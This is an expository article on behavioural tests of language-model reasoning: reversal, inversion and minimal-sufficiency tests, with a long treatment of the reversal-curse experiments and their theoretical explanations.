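# Reversal, inversion and minimal-sufficiency tests of reasoning in language models

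## What the tests are and how one is built

Researchers use reversal, inversion and minimal-sufficiency tests to find out how a large language model arrives at an answer. In a reversal test, the researcher asks about the same relation in the opposite direction. In an inversion test, the researcher supplies the original answer and asks for one of the facts that was originally given. In a minimal-sufficiency test, the researcher deletes parts of the input, or of the model's written reasoning, to find a small set of parts that still yields the same answer.

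All of these tests are behavioural, meaning that they compare a model's inputs with its outputs without examining what happens inside. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this behavioural level of evidence from a representational level (what information the model's internal activations encode) and a mechanistic level (whether the model causally uses that information). Mechanistic work needs access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which mostly confines it to small models and narrow tasks. A behavioural test needs only a prompt and a reply, which helps explain why behavioural evidence dominates the field. *Position* (2026) proposes using behavioural tests to identify a pattern, then internal analysis to work out how the network implements it.

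### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, *x*, it computes a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v | x) = exp(s_v) / Σ_w exp(s_w)

Here *v* is one candidate for the next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software then picks a token, often by a random draw from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of output takes many hundreds of these rounds.

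Training uses the same probability. Under the standard rule, the loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that should have come next, and training changes the weights to lower the average loss. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses this rule. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.01 it is 4.6. Raising that probability lowers the loss whether the model gets to the token by calculation or by memory.

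A trained model has in-weights knowledge, which it learned from the training data, and in-context knowledge, which is in the prompt. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that identical prompts can produce different responses, sometimes even when the software always picks the most probable token, because of differences in implementation and hardware. Careful experimenters therefore ask the same question several times.

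A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates it with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light and is first ground, then drowned. A system without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube", then explained line by line why it fit. A system with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next, so a chain of thought can help the model reach its answer. Once it has written an intermediate result such as "24", a later step can build on it. But a model can also write a fluent explanation after it has already answered, as the first system did.

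Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning matches the process that produced its answer. That process is hard to read directly from a network. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) note in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that researchers typically detect unfaithfulness through inconsistent behaviour instead, for example when a model argues for the same answer to two questions that contradict each other.

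A correct answer is weak evidence of how a model reasoned. Mondorf and Plank's *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) defines reasoning as drawing conclusions from available information, usually a set of premises. It separates reasoning performance (how often the conclusion is right) from reasoning behaviour (how the system reaches it), and accuracy measures only performance. The survey cites a study in which models' success at arithmetic correlated markedly with how often a problem's terms occurred in the training data, which should be irrelevant to doing the sum.

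The tests examine the structure of a model's reasoning: which premises an answer depends on, in which direction an inference can run, and which steps the inference relies on.

### One problem, three tests

A small example problem is "Ana buys 4 boxes of eggs. Each box holds 6 eggs. She breaks 3 eggs on the way home. The shop opens at nine. How many whole eggs are left?" The answer is 4 × 6 − 3 = 21.

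A model can produce the same answer, 21, in different ways. It can multiply and subtract, or it can recall the answer because the same problem was in its training data. It may also follow a habit such as "multiply the first two numbers, subtract the third", which stops working when the sentences are reordered.

To invert the problem, give the 21 and ask for the boxes: Ana buys some boxes of 6 eggs, breaks 3 and has 21 left; how many boxes did she buy? Now the solver must add and then divide, (21 + 3) / 6 = 4, and a memorised 21 is useless. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, automated this for whole collections of mathematics problems:

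1. A program picks one number in the problem at random and masks it.
2. It adds the original answer as a known fact and asks for the masked number.
3. A language model rewrites the result as a natural-sounding problem.
4. A language model acting as verifier tries to solve the new problem. The program discards the item if more than one answer fits, if the text gives the masked number away, or if the verifier's answer differs from it.

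The egg problem shows why the last step is necessary. If the program masks "nine", a model can't calculate the shop's opening hour from the 21 eggs. If the rewritten text mentions "her four boxes", a model can copy the answer without inferring anything.

Inversion also covers swapping the two parts of an if-then statement. "If the shop is open, it is past nine" does not imply "if it is past nine, the shop is open", because the shop may be closed on Sundays. A model passes this kind of test by not inferring the second statement from the first.

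In a reversal test where Ana has 21 eggs and Ben has 15, the correct answer to "Does Ana have more eggs than Ben?" is yes, and the correct answer to "Does Ben have more eggs than Ana?" is no. A model that answers yes to both, in separate conversations, has contradicted itself, and an observer can see this without working out how many eggs either person has. If Ben also had 21 eggs, answering no to both would be correct. Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out pairs of questions for which giving the same answer to both would not be a contradiction.

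A reversal test can also use a single fact instead of a comparison. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented sentences, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time", and then asked who directed it. This tests knowledge stored in the model's weights, since the sentence is absent from the prompt. The distinction matters because the same paper reports that models can draw the reverse conclusion when the sentence is in the prompt.

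The minimal-sufficiency test works by deleting sentences from the text. Deleting the sentence about opening hours leaves the answer at 21, while deleting the one about broken eggs changes it to 24. If either sentence about the boxes is deleted, the text no longer determines an answer. If a model still answers 21 after the sentence about broken eggs is deleted, the 21 probably came from somewhere other than the text. The first three sentences are a sufficient set because they preserve the answer when kept alone. They are also an irreducible set because the answer of 21 no longer follows if any one of them is deleted.

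An irreducible set of sentences is not always the smallest sufficient set. If we add a fifth sentence, "Ana leaves the shop with 24 eggs," then that sentence and the one about the breakage form a sufficient set of two, but the original three sentences are still sufficient and irreducible. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, use "minimal core" only for the smallest sufficient set and note that there may be several of the same size.

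They also define leave-one-out necessity, the harm done when one element goes and all the others stay:

Δ_t = loss without element t − loss with everything

Suppose a model gives 21 a probability of 0.9 on the full text and 0.05 without the breakage sentence. The loss rises from 0.11 to 3.00, so Δ is about 2.9. In the five-sentence version, if a solver uses the text properly, each sentence about the boxes scores close to zero because the solver can use "24 eggs" instead. "24 eggs" also scores close to zero because the solver can use the sentences about the boxes. Low leave-one-out necessity can therefore mean either that an element is irrelevant or that it has a substitute.

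A test must also state what "preserves the answer" means. Chowdhury and Manocha distinguish keeping the same top answer from keeping roughly the same probabilities over all answers. A cut that lowers the probability of 21 from 95% to 55% keeps the top answer but may fail the stricter standard. They compare against the model's original answer, whether or not it was correct. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, instead require the correct answer in at least four of five sampled completions. They delete steps from chains of thought. Before the search begins, they remove closing lines such as "so the answer is 21", which would be sufficient by themselves because the model could copy the answer.

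Researchers use the names loosely. Zhao and colleagues call the problems they create "reversed problems" and connect them with the "reversal curse", Berglund and colleagues' name for the failure on facts. *Bidirectional Curriculum Generation* (2026) gives instructions for creating a "reversed version" of a problem by turning one of the original conditions into the unknown. Both are inversions in the sense above. Swapping Ana and Ben requires no new calculation, but recovering the number of boxes requires different operations and may be harder or easier than the original problem, so failure at one is weak evidence about the other.

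### The five parts of a test

Software engineers had a general form for such experiments before language models came along. In metamorphic testing, a tester who cannot say what the right output is checks instead whether the outputs for related inputs stand in the right relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write this as an implication from an input relation to an output relation:

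R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where *f* is the system under test. They collected 191 such relations from 44 papers. One of them covers the egg comparison: swap the two entities in an asymmetrical relation, and the output should be the opposite relation.

Correct answers must satisfy the relation, but wrong answers can satisfy it too. Suppose Ana has more eggs than Ben. If a model answers that Ben has more and that Ana does not, its answers are consistent but both wrong. When two answers violate the relation, at least one is wrong, but the violation alone does not show which.

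To a base item, a transformation and an expected relation, a test of reasoning adds a control transformation and a score for the pair. For the eggs, the parts could look like this:

| | Reversal | Inversion | Minimal sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base item | Does Ana (21 eggs) have more than Ben (15)? | 4 boxes of 6, 3 broken: how many eggs are left? | The same problem in four sentences |
| Transformation | Swap Ana and Ben | Give the 21, ask for the boxes | Delete a sentence |
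| Expected relation | Opposite answers | The new answer is the masked 4 | 21 survives only if the sentence was not needed |
| Control | Does Ben have fewer eggs than Ana? | Same question with 5 boxes (27) | Delete a sentence at random |
| Score | Share of pairs with both answers right | Share of pairs solved in both forms | Share of text removed, and how often 21 survives |

A control is needed because a changed answer may come from the wording rather than the change under study. Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults; most of the false alarms came from the limits of applying the method to natural language. The question "Does Ben have fewer eggs than Ana?" swaps the names but keeps the answer yes, so a model that gets this wrong has trouble with the order of the names, not specifically with the reversed relation. Berglund and colleagues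 used two controls. They asked questions in the same direction as the training sentence to confirm that the model had learned the fact, and they compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. For deletion, Chowdhury and Manocha remove the same proportion of steps at random. In the four-sentence egg problem, a random deletion leaves the answer intact one time in four, so a method for finding the dispensable sentence has to do better than that. Controls also help with off-distribution inputs, which are so unlike the training texts that the model's behaviour on them may not be typical.

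Scoring each problem together with its inversion shows how often a model solves both, which can't be determined from separate accuracies on the originals and the inversions. If a model solves 80 of 100 original problems and 80 of their 100 inversions, it may have solved the same 80 problems in both forms, or it may have solved 60 in both forms, 20 only in the original form and another 20 only in the inverted form. Zhao and colleagues therefore sort each pair into one of four classes: right both times, right only on the original, right only on the inversion, or wrong both times. The difference between accuracy on questions and accuracy on pairs is even larger for a model that always says yes on yes/no reversals, because it gets half of the questions right but no complete pairs.

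### Three views of the results

On one view, these tests reveal whether a system is reasoning. A system that has really drawn an inference should be able to make it in either direction and work back from the result to a given, and its answer should depend on the premises that matter. Berglund and colleagues similarly describe the reversal failure as a basic failure of logical deduction in training, though they add that this is a simplification.

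Others argue that the tests mostly reveal the effects of training data and unusual inputs, because a model may store a fact in the direction in which it appeared in training, and because few people write problems with sentences missing. Ma and colleagues found some support for this view. When they added uninformative sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, a model's success rate on reversed facts rose from near zero to 50%.

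A third position is that behaviour cannot settle the matter without internal evidence, because very different systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the gap between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and look to close it by studying internal mechanisms.

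## The view that reversed facts expose a missing logical step

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Berglund and colleagues begin with this example and call the generalisation so basic "that it seems trivial". If A and B are the same person, then B and A are the same person, and a conventional database of facts reflects this. A language model that has learned "A is B" but cannot produce A when given B therefore seems to lack one of the simplest steps in reasoning. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that children pick up the general rule after meeting only a handful of facts in both orders, and treats this ability as a basic part of human intelligence.

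The failure may have been hard to notice at first because the internet probably contains the most common facts in both orders, so a model can answer questions in either direction without reversing anything. Many rarer facts appear only once, and so in only one order. People also nearly always write song lyrics in order, for example, and capable models fail to recall the lines in reverse.

### The reversal-curse experiments of 2023

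Berglund and colleagues invented facts that could not have been in any model's training data. They had GPT-4 write fictitious names and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, "the composer of Abyssal Melodies", and sorted the pairs into three groups of 30 facts. Training sentences put the name before the description in the name-first group and after it in the description-first group. The "both" group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers never tested those facts, and included them only so that a model could learn that facts tend to appear in both orders. With 30 wordings of each fact in each order used, the training set had 3,600 short documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents (trained the finished model a little further), then tested it on each fact from the first two groups with ten new wordings.

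When the question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) gave the right name for 96.7% of the description-first questions and the right description for 50.0% of the name-first ones. The second score was lower partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a long description than for a name. With the order reversed, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%. Picking one of the 30 description-first names at random would have scored 3.3%.

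A model could score zero and still have learned a faint association, too weak to make the correct name its top answer. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the correct name and a random name in four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. None of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in 11 of them the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probabilities were −10.47 for correct names and −10.28 for random names, both equivalent to about 3 in 100,000. As far as this test can detect, training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" did not make his name more likely after the description.

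Changing the training settings did not help, nor did switching to Meta's Llama-1. After training on 40,000 documents (100 facts per group, 100 wordings each), the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on description-first facts when tested in the training order and exactly 0% in reverse.

The question-and-answer experiment used instructions instead of facts. Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, for example a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web". One version of the training set put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer") and the other put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training set also contained the plain question followed by its answer, to show the model what the instructions meant. The other 100 pairs were used for testing. Llama-1 models with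 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answered over 80% correctly after question-first training and under 7% after answer-first training. The researchers attributed the few correct answers after answer-first training to chance, since a model that repeats some answer from its training will occasionally give the right one. An instruction is not a statement of identity, so the failure extends beyond the rule that A = B implies B = A.

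The celebrity experiment involved no fine-tuning. The researchers took the 1,000 most popular people on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity 33% of the time.

People often quote these two percentages together, but they have different denominators. The 79% is a share of all the parents, while the 33% is a share of only the parents GPT-4 had already named, so its forward score on those same pairs is 100% by construction. The 33% also counts a success if any one of ten attempts produced the celebrity; the average over single attempts was 28%. A model that names Tom Cruise's sister instead of him has still correctly named a child of that parent. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) criticises this scoring because it cannot establish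 whether an answer is correct, and replaces the data with a set that lists all the children of each parent.

OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, so Berglund and colleagues ran the test on Llama-1 models without such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. But nobody outside the companies knows how often the training texts put the parent first, and the researchers call their conclusions from this experiment tentative. The main evidence therefore comes from their tests with invented facts.

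### Inverse search and influence functions

Language models learn most of their facts in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text, rather than from fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, addressed this difference by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, then their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people and were tested on questions about the other half.

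Average accuracy on forward questions, such as which city a named person was born in, was over 96.6% when the training data gave each biography in five wordings with the sentences shuffled. Accuracy was near zero on inverse questions, which listed attributes and asked for the person, even when the question gave every attribute and asked only for a first name. Training had included this kind of question about up to 50,000 other people, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the result. Accuracy improved only when the training biographies put some of the attributes before the name. Larger models and data on up to 5 million people gave the same result.

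Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. They offer this only as an illustration, because they could not control GPT-4's training data. The result is also weaker evidence for a missing logical step than the biographies, since no rule of logic leads from a sentence in a novel to the one before it.

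Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, started from the training texts. An influence function estimates how much a given training text *z* raises the log-probability of a given completion *q*:

influence of z on q ≈ (1/N) · ∇log p(q)ᵀ G⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

Here *N* is the number of training texts, and the gradient, ∇log p, is the direction in which the weights must move to make a text more probable. G⁻¹ rescales that direction according to how much the model's outputs change when the weights change. The score is high when learning *z* moves the weights in a direction that also makes *q* more probable.

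The training texts with the most influence on the completion "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was" consistently mentioned the office before the name. The researchers then wrote sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured the influence each would have. Rewordings scored high as long as they kept the meaning and put the name last, but the score dropped when the name came first. Deleting the office from the reversed sentence made essentially no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name "Zorald Pfaff" alone and not from any link with the presidency. Berglund and colleagues' comparison with random names also supports this conclusion.

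Translation showed a similar pattern. In one example, English text followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin completion. With the Mandarin first, the same text had an influence of 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone. The researchers say the drop is usually tenfold or more, but in this example it was roughly fourfold.

The largest model Grosse and colleagues studied had 52 billion parameters and had learned from ordinary pretraining data rather than from either set of invented facts. However, an influence function is an approximation around the model's final weights, and they caution that a model could still learn to generalise across word orders through processes that the approximation misses. The training experiments showed the same failure without relying on that approximation.

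### From a failed answer to a missing step

A model could fail a reversed question simply because it never learned the fact or because it cannot reverse any statement. Its answers to questions in the training order rule out the first explanation. The in-prompt results rule out the second, since every size of GPT-3 reversed between 97% and 100% of the facts when given the original sentence and three worked examples. So training on the sentence did not connect B to A, even though the model can reverse a sentence in its prompt.

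That argument works only for models that pass the in-prompt test. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a context such as "The son of Michael is John" and had it complete "The father of John is". GPT-2 still strongly preferred a wrong name, while the newer and larger Mistral-7B did not have this problem. For a model as weak as GPT-2, a failure on stored facts may be weak evidence about training in particular.

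It is less clear that the missing connection is a *logical* step, because nobody can directly test whether a model deduced "B is A" in training. Models learn to predict what people would write, which is not always true, so a model might have made the inference without showing it in its output. Berglund, Tong and colleagues dropped the phrase about a failure of logical deduction from a later version of their abstract.

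Their alternative argument is statistical. Writers vary the order of their sentences, so a body of text that contains "A is B" is more likely than others to contain "B is A" as well. A system that is good at predicting text should learn this pattern and, after training on one sentence, raise the probability of the other. The researchers call the failure to do so a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the model has not learned from its data how facts tend to recur. This argument is harder to dismiss because it relies on what the model was trained to do and needs no assumption about logic. However, it shows only that training did not form a useful association, and the model might still handle identity perfectly well whenever both names are in its context.

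The missing step must also be valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B is often not a proper reversal. The reverse of "Mary is Tom's mother" is "Tom is Mary's son", not "Tom is Mary's mother", and a model that swapped everything it read would learn many false statements. Swapping is valid for the invented descriptions because each picks out one person.

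The results also do not show that models infer nothing from their training data. In a reply to comments on the online version, one of the paper's authors described related experiments in which a fine-tuned model answered in German by combining facts from two separate training documents, neither of which was in the prompt. This worked only when the training set contained at least ten paraphrases of every fact, and the researchers had no good explanation for why the paraphrases helped. The claim that models cannot reason from what they learned in training is hard to square with this result, because models sometimes make an inference that looks harder than reversal even though they fail at reversal.

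The same author doubted that the failure mattered much in practice, since many facts appear in both directions during training and nobody had noticed the problem until 2023.

### The comparison with human recall

An online essay, *The "Reversal Curse": you still aren't antropomorphising enough*, treats the reversal failure as an ordinary effect of what is salient in memory, known in humans as associative recall asymmetry, and denies that it proves a lack of logical skill. Berglund and colleagues partly agree. They note that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and that a series of psychological studies found backward recall harder than forward recall. In one study they cite, by Li and Lewandowsky (1995), changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two depend on different mechanisms. But they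 know of no human effect as stark as the one in GPT-3, which showed no ability at all to answer in the reverse order.

Allen-Zhu and Li grant that inverse search can be hard for people, so they added tasks on Chinese idioms and poems. They describe these tasks as "allegedly simple" for many high-school graduates in Chinese education, but GPT-4 struggled with them. The qualifier "allegedly" is fair because this human baseline is based on reputation.

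The alphabet is a poor comparison. Its order is all there is to remember, and reciting it backwards means producing 26 items in an unpractised sequence, while naming the composer of a piece takes only one. People also have an advantage because they can practise the reverse order as they learn. A reader who comes across "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" can pause and think "so that's who wrote it". One of the reversal-curse authors suspected something similar, commenting that people suffer less from the problem "because of how we learn facts".

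In a fair test, people would read the same invented facts many times, always in one order, while kept too busy to rehearse them. Later, they would be tested in both directions without the text, and the correct name would be compared with random ones. Their quick answers should be compared with those of a model that answers at once, and their unhurried answers with those of a model that writes out a chain of thought. If people's accuracy fell from nearly perfect in the learned order to chance in reverse, the model's failure would look like a general property of learning in one direction. A drop from only 95% to 80% would make the claim that models lack something people have much stronger.

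### Reversed facts in current models

The models in the 2023 experiments are long out of date. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists the reversal curse among failures of formal reasoning, but its example, GPT-4 failing to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, dates from 2023.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the name that comes later in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. One article says that the band Love and Money was formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson, so the direct question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band. Each question came in two wordings, and the models answered each wording eight times. A fact counted as recalled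 in a given direction only if more than half of the gradable answers to both wordings were right. The main comparison covers only facts that a model had stored, which the researchers checked by having it complete the original passage or answer a question placed at the end of it.

Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the direct form and 74% in reverse. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse. Letting GPT-5 think before answering added 12 points to the direct score and 19 to the reverse score, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. The gap did not narrow for the small open-weight Gemma 3 models.

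The check for stored facts asks for the same name as the direct question, which favours the direct form and could make the gap between direct and reverse questions look larger than it is. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all facts and still found reverse questions substantially harder. Some reverse questions also contain an extra clue to make the answer unique, which may make the gap look smaller than it is. For example, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question also names the director.

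In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions and merely have trouble recalling it. The result doesn't establish this, because a model with no reverse link could still answer correctly. The answer options include "Love and Money", so the model needs only the forward link from that name to Bobby Paterson to recognise the right option.

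A chain of thought may help in a similar way, because a model can write down candidate bands and check each one forwards. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 used this kind of workaround on the Bible. When asked for the verse before a given one, it wrote out the verse number, subtracted one and recited the verse with that number. Calderon and colleagues instead favour the explanation that thinking helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning brings out answers to simple factual questions that are otherwise effectively unreachable, although a model that invents intermediate facts is more likely to end with a wrong answer.

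A gap of 9 points is far smaller than the total failure of 2023, but it was measured on Wikipedia facts, which may well appear in both orders in a large model's training data. Models still fail when researchers make sure that they see the facts in only one order. When Ma and colleagues left out their extra sentences and trained a model in one direction only, on 100 randomly paired married couples or 100 parents and children, its accuracy on the reversed questions stayed at zero.

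The evidence from 2026 thus supports the claim that ordinary training on "A is B" still does not teach a model "B is A", although a strong model can often get to A anyway, through other texts or by reasoning when asked. This is narrower than the claim that models cannot reverse a fact. Even a model that passes a reversal test may not hold a single fact that it can use both ways. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models whose training had fixed the failure stored the two directions as separate entries.

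## The view that reversed facts expose how training stores knowledge

A model trained from left to right on "Alice's husband is Bob" has to predict "Bob" after "Alice's husband is", but it never has to predict "Alice" from "Bob". On the rival view, this is enough to explain the reversal failure. Training stores a link from Alice to Bob, but the reversed question needs a link from Bob to Alice, which training did not store. If so, the failure reflects how the model stores and retrieves facts, and it is weak evidence about whether the model can reason. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes the direction of training as the prevailing explanation.

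That direction comes from the order of the text and the rule that the model can use only earlier tokens. The loss itself does not impose a direction. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models trained from scratch on fully reversed text learned about as fast as ordinary ones. Such a model would presumably have the opposite failure, recalling Alice when given Bob but not Bob when given Alice.

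### The reverse block that stays at zero

Ma and colleagues derive the failure in a model small enough to solve on paper. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, but with a single layer. The input is a name *s* and a relation *r*, and the model gives a score to every possible answer. Ma and colleagues fix the attention, the part of the network that decides how much each input token counts, so that both tokens count equally. That leaves one table of weights to train, W, with a column for each input and a row for each answer *y*:

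score(y) = ½ · (W[y, s] + W[y, r])

This table has a column for "husband" but none for "wife", because the derivation represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". For "wife", the model subtracts the husband column instead of adding it. This assumption favors the model, since it builds in the knowledge that the two relations are inverses.

Many different tables would answer every training question correctly. Ma and colleagues use an earlier theorem about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps, to find out which table training arrives at. Under their assumptions, the weights move towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that score each right answer at least 1 higher than every wrong one. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low when a few simple patterns account for the whole matrix.

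The part of the table that links names to names has four blocks. In each block, what matters is how far the entries for true pairs exceed the entries for false ones:

- *l*: wife in, husband out (the forward block)
- *g*: husband in, wife out (the reverse block)
- *f*: wife in, the same wife out
- *m*: husband in, the same husband out

The norm depends on these four numbers through the term

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2·|fm − gl|)

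Forward training requires *l* to be at least 1 but does not constrain *g*. The proof shows that *f* and *m* end at zero, so the term reduces to 1 + |g|, which is smallest when *g* is zero. Any nonzero weight in the reverse block would raise the norm without improving any training answer.

With two couples, Alice and Bob and Carol and Dave, the solution in the proof works out as follows, leaving aside the factor ½:

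| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dave | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Carol | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Bob | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Dave | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The model scores candidates for Alice's husband by adding the "Alice" and "husband" columns. Bob gets 0.75 and everyone else gets −0.25, a margin of exactly 1. It scores candidates for Bob's wife by subtracting the "husband" column from the "Bob" column. Alice and Carol each get 0.17, while both men get −0.17. These scores separate the wives from the men but don't distinguish Alice from Carol. Longer training makes all the numbers larger but leaves the two women tied. Berglund and colleagues saw the same thing in GPT-3, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

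*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* gives a shorter argument that doesn't use the norm. A weight changes in training only if the loss depends on it. When the model predicts Bob from Alice, Bob is not in the input, so the loss doesn't depend on the "Bob" column and the column's gradient is exactly zero. For a two-token sequence and weights that start at zero, the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse probability stays at 1 divided by the vocabulary size.

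In a large model, names span several tokens and many layers contribute to the output, so no single column corresponds only to Bob. The proofs show that plain training produces the failure in the simplest case, but they don't show that it must do so in every model. A defender of the missing-step view could also accept this and reply that it only explains why the model never draws the inference. The storage account adds something to that view only if the failure also varies with details of storage that are unrelated to logic.

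### Sentences that add no information

Ma and colleagues derive their remedy from the same formula. They add sentences that map each name to itself, called an identity bridge, which force *f* and *m* up to at least 1. With *f*, *l* and *m* all at 1, the term is √5, or about 2.24, if the reverse block is empty, and 2 if *g* is also 1. An empty reverse block therefore no longer minimizes the term, and Ma and colleagues prove that *g* is now positive. In a one-layer model with ten pairs, adding these sentences raised accuracy on reversed questions from the untrained level to 100%.

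The plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work in a real language model, however. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and it never learned the reversed facts from that wording. What worked was a training set with three kinds of question for each couple:

1. The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (Six copies.)
2. The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
3. The name of Bob is? Bob.

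The test question was "The wife of Bob is?" In this form, the task resembles a different inference, in which someone knows that John lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and guesses that Mike speaks Japanese because he lives there too. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name, and "Alice's husband" has a known wife, so the model has to infer that "Bob" has the same wife. It did so for about half of the couples.

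The other half shows how fragile the effect is. Within a few training steps, the model learned to repeat whatever name followed "wife of", giving Bob as his own wife nearly every time. This error fell to about 10%, then slowly became more common again alongside the correct answers. Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. It also varied with weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Accuracy was 12% with weight decay at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

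If the model failed because it lacked a rule of logic, its performance should not depend on whether a name is "Sophia" or "Catalina". These results therefore favour the storage account, though they come from only one small model and 100 couples per task. The remedy also comes closer to teaching the reversed fact directly than it first appears. No training sentence states that Bob's wife is Alice, but the second question does give the model practice in producing "Alice" after the word "wife". Ma and colleagues also turned off the usual shuffling so that the sentences about one couple fell into the same training batch.

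### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

If the model can make the inference and lacks only the stored link, supplying the fact in the prompt should fix the problem. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this by either fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on Berglund and colleagues' training set of invented celebrities or putting the same training set in the prompt. They compared the probability the model gave the right name with those it gave three wrong ones. Accuracy on reversed questions was nearly perfect with the facts in the prompt and near zero after fine-tuning.

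Near-zero accuracy is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the description in the question. This looks like a learned habit rather than a failure to deduce.

Lampinen and colleagues also used 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the advantage of the prompt over fine-tuning was smaller there. They suspect that strings of nonsense words interfere with reasoning over a long prompt. A third data set used nonsense words to describe 110 categories of animals and objects, with properties that each category inherits from the one above it, as eagles inherit traits from birds. Here fine-tuning alone gave above-chance accuracy on reversed facts. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, and can use that trait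 to link eagles back to birds. A fact is therefore easier to recall in reverse when it is connected to many others, as most facts about the real world are.

The prompt does not rescue every model, as GPT-2's failure with fathers and sons showed. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* also followed small models of the same design as their training text grew from 12 million to 50 million tokens. The measure was the margin between the two names in the prompt,

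Δ = log p(right name) − log p(wrong name)

which is negative when the model favours the wrong name. GPT-2's margin grew more negative up to 30 million tokens and recovered only slightly at 50 million. The paper's own design, which compresses each sentence into a single vector and lets later sentences draw on it, improved from about −2.5 to −1.1, but at −1.1 the wrong name is still three times as probable as the right one.

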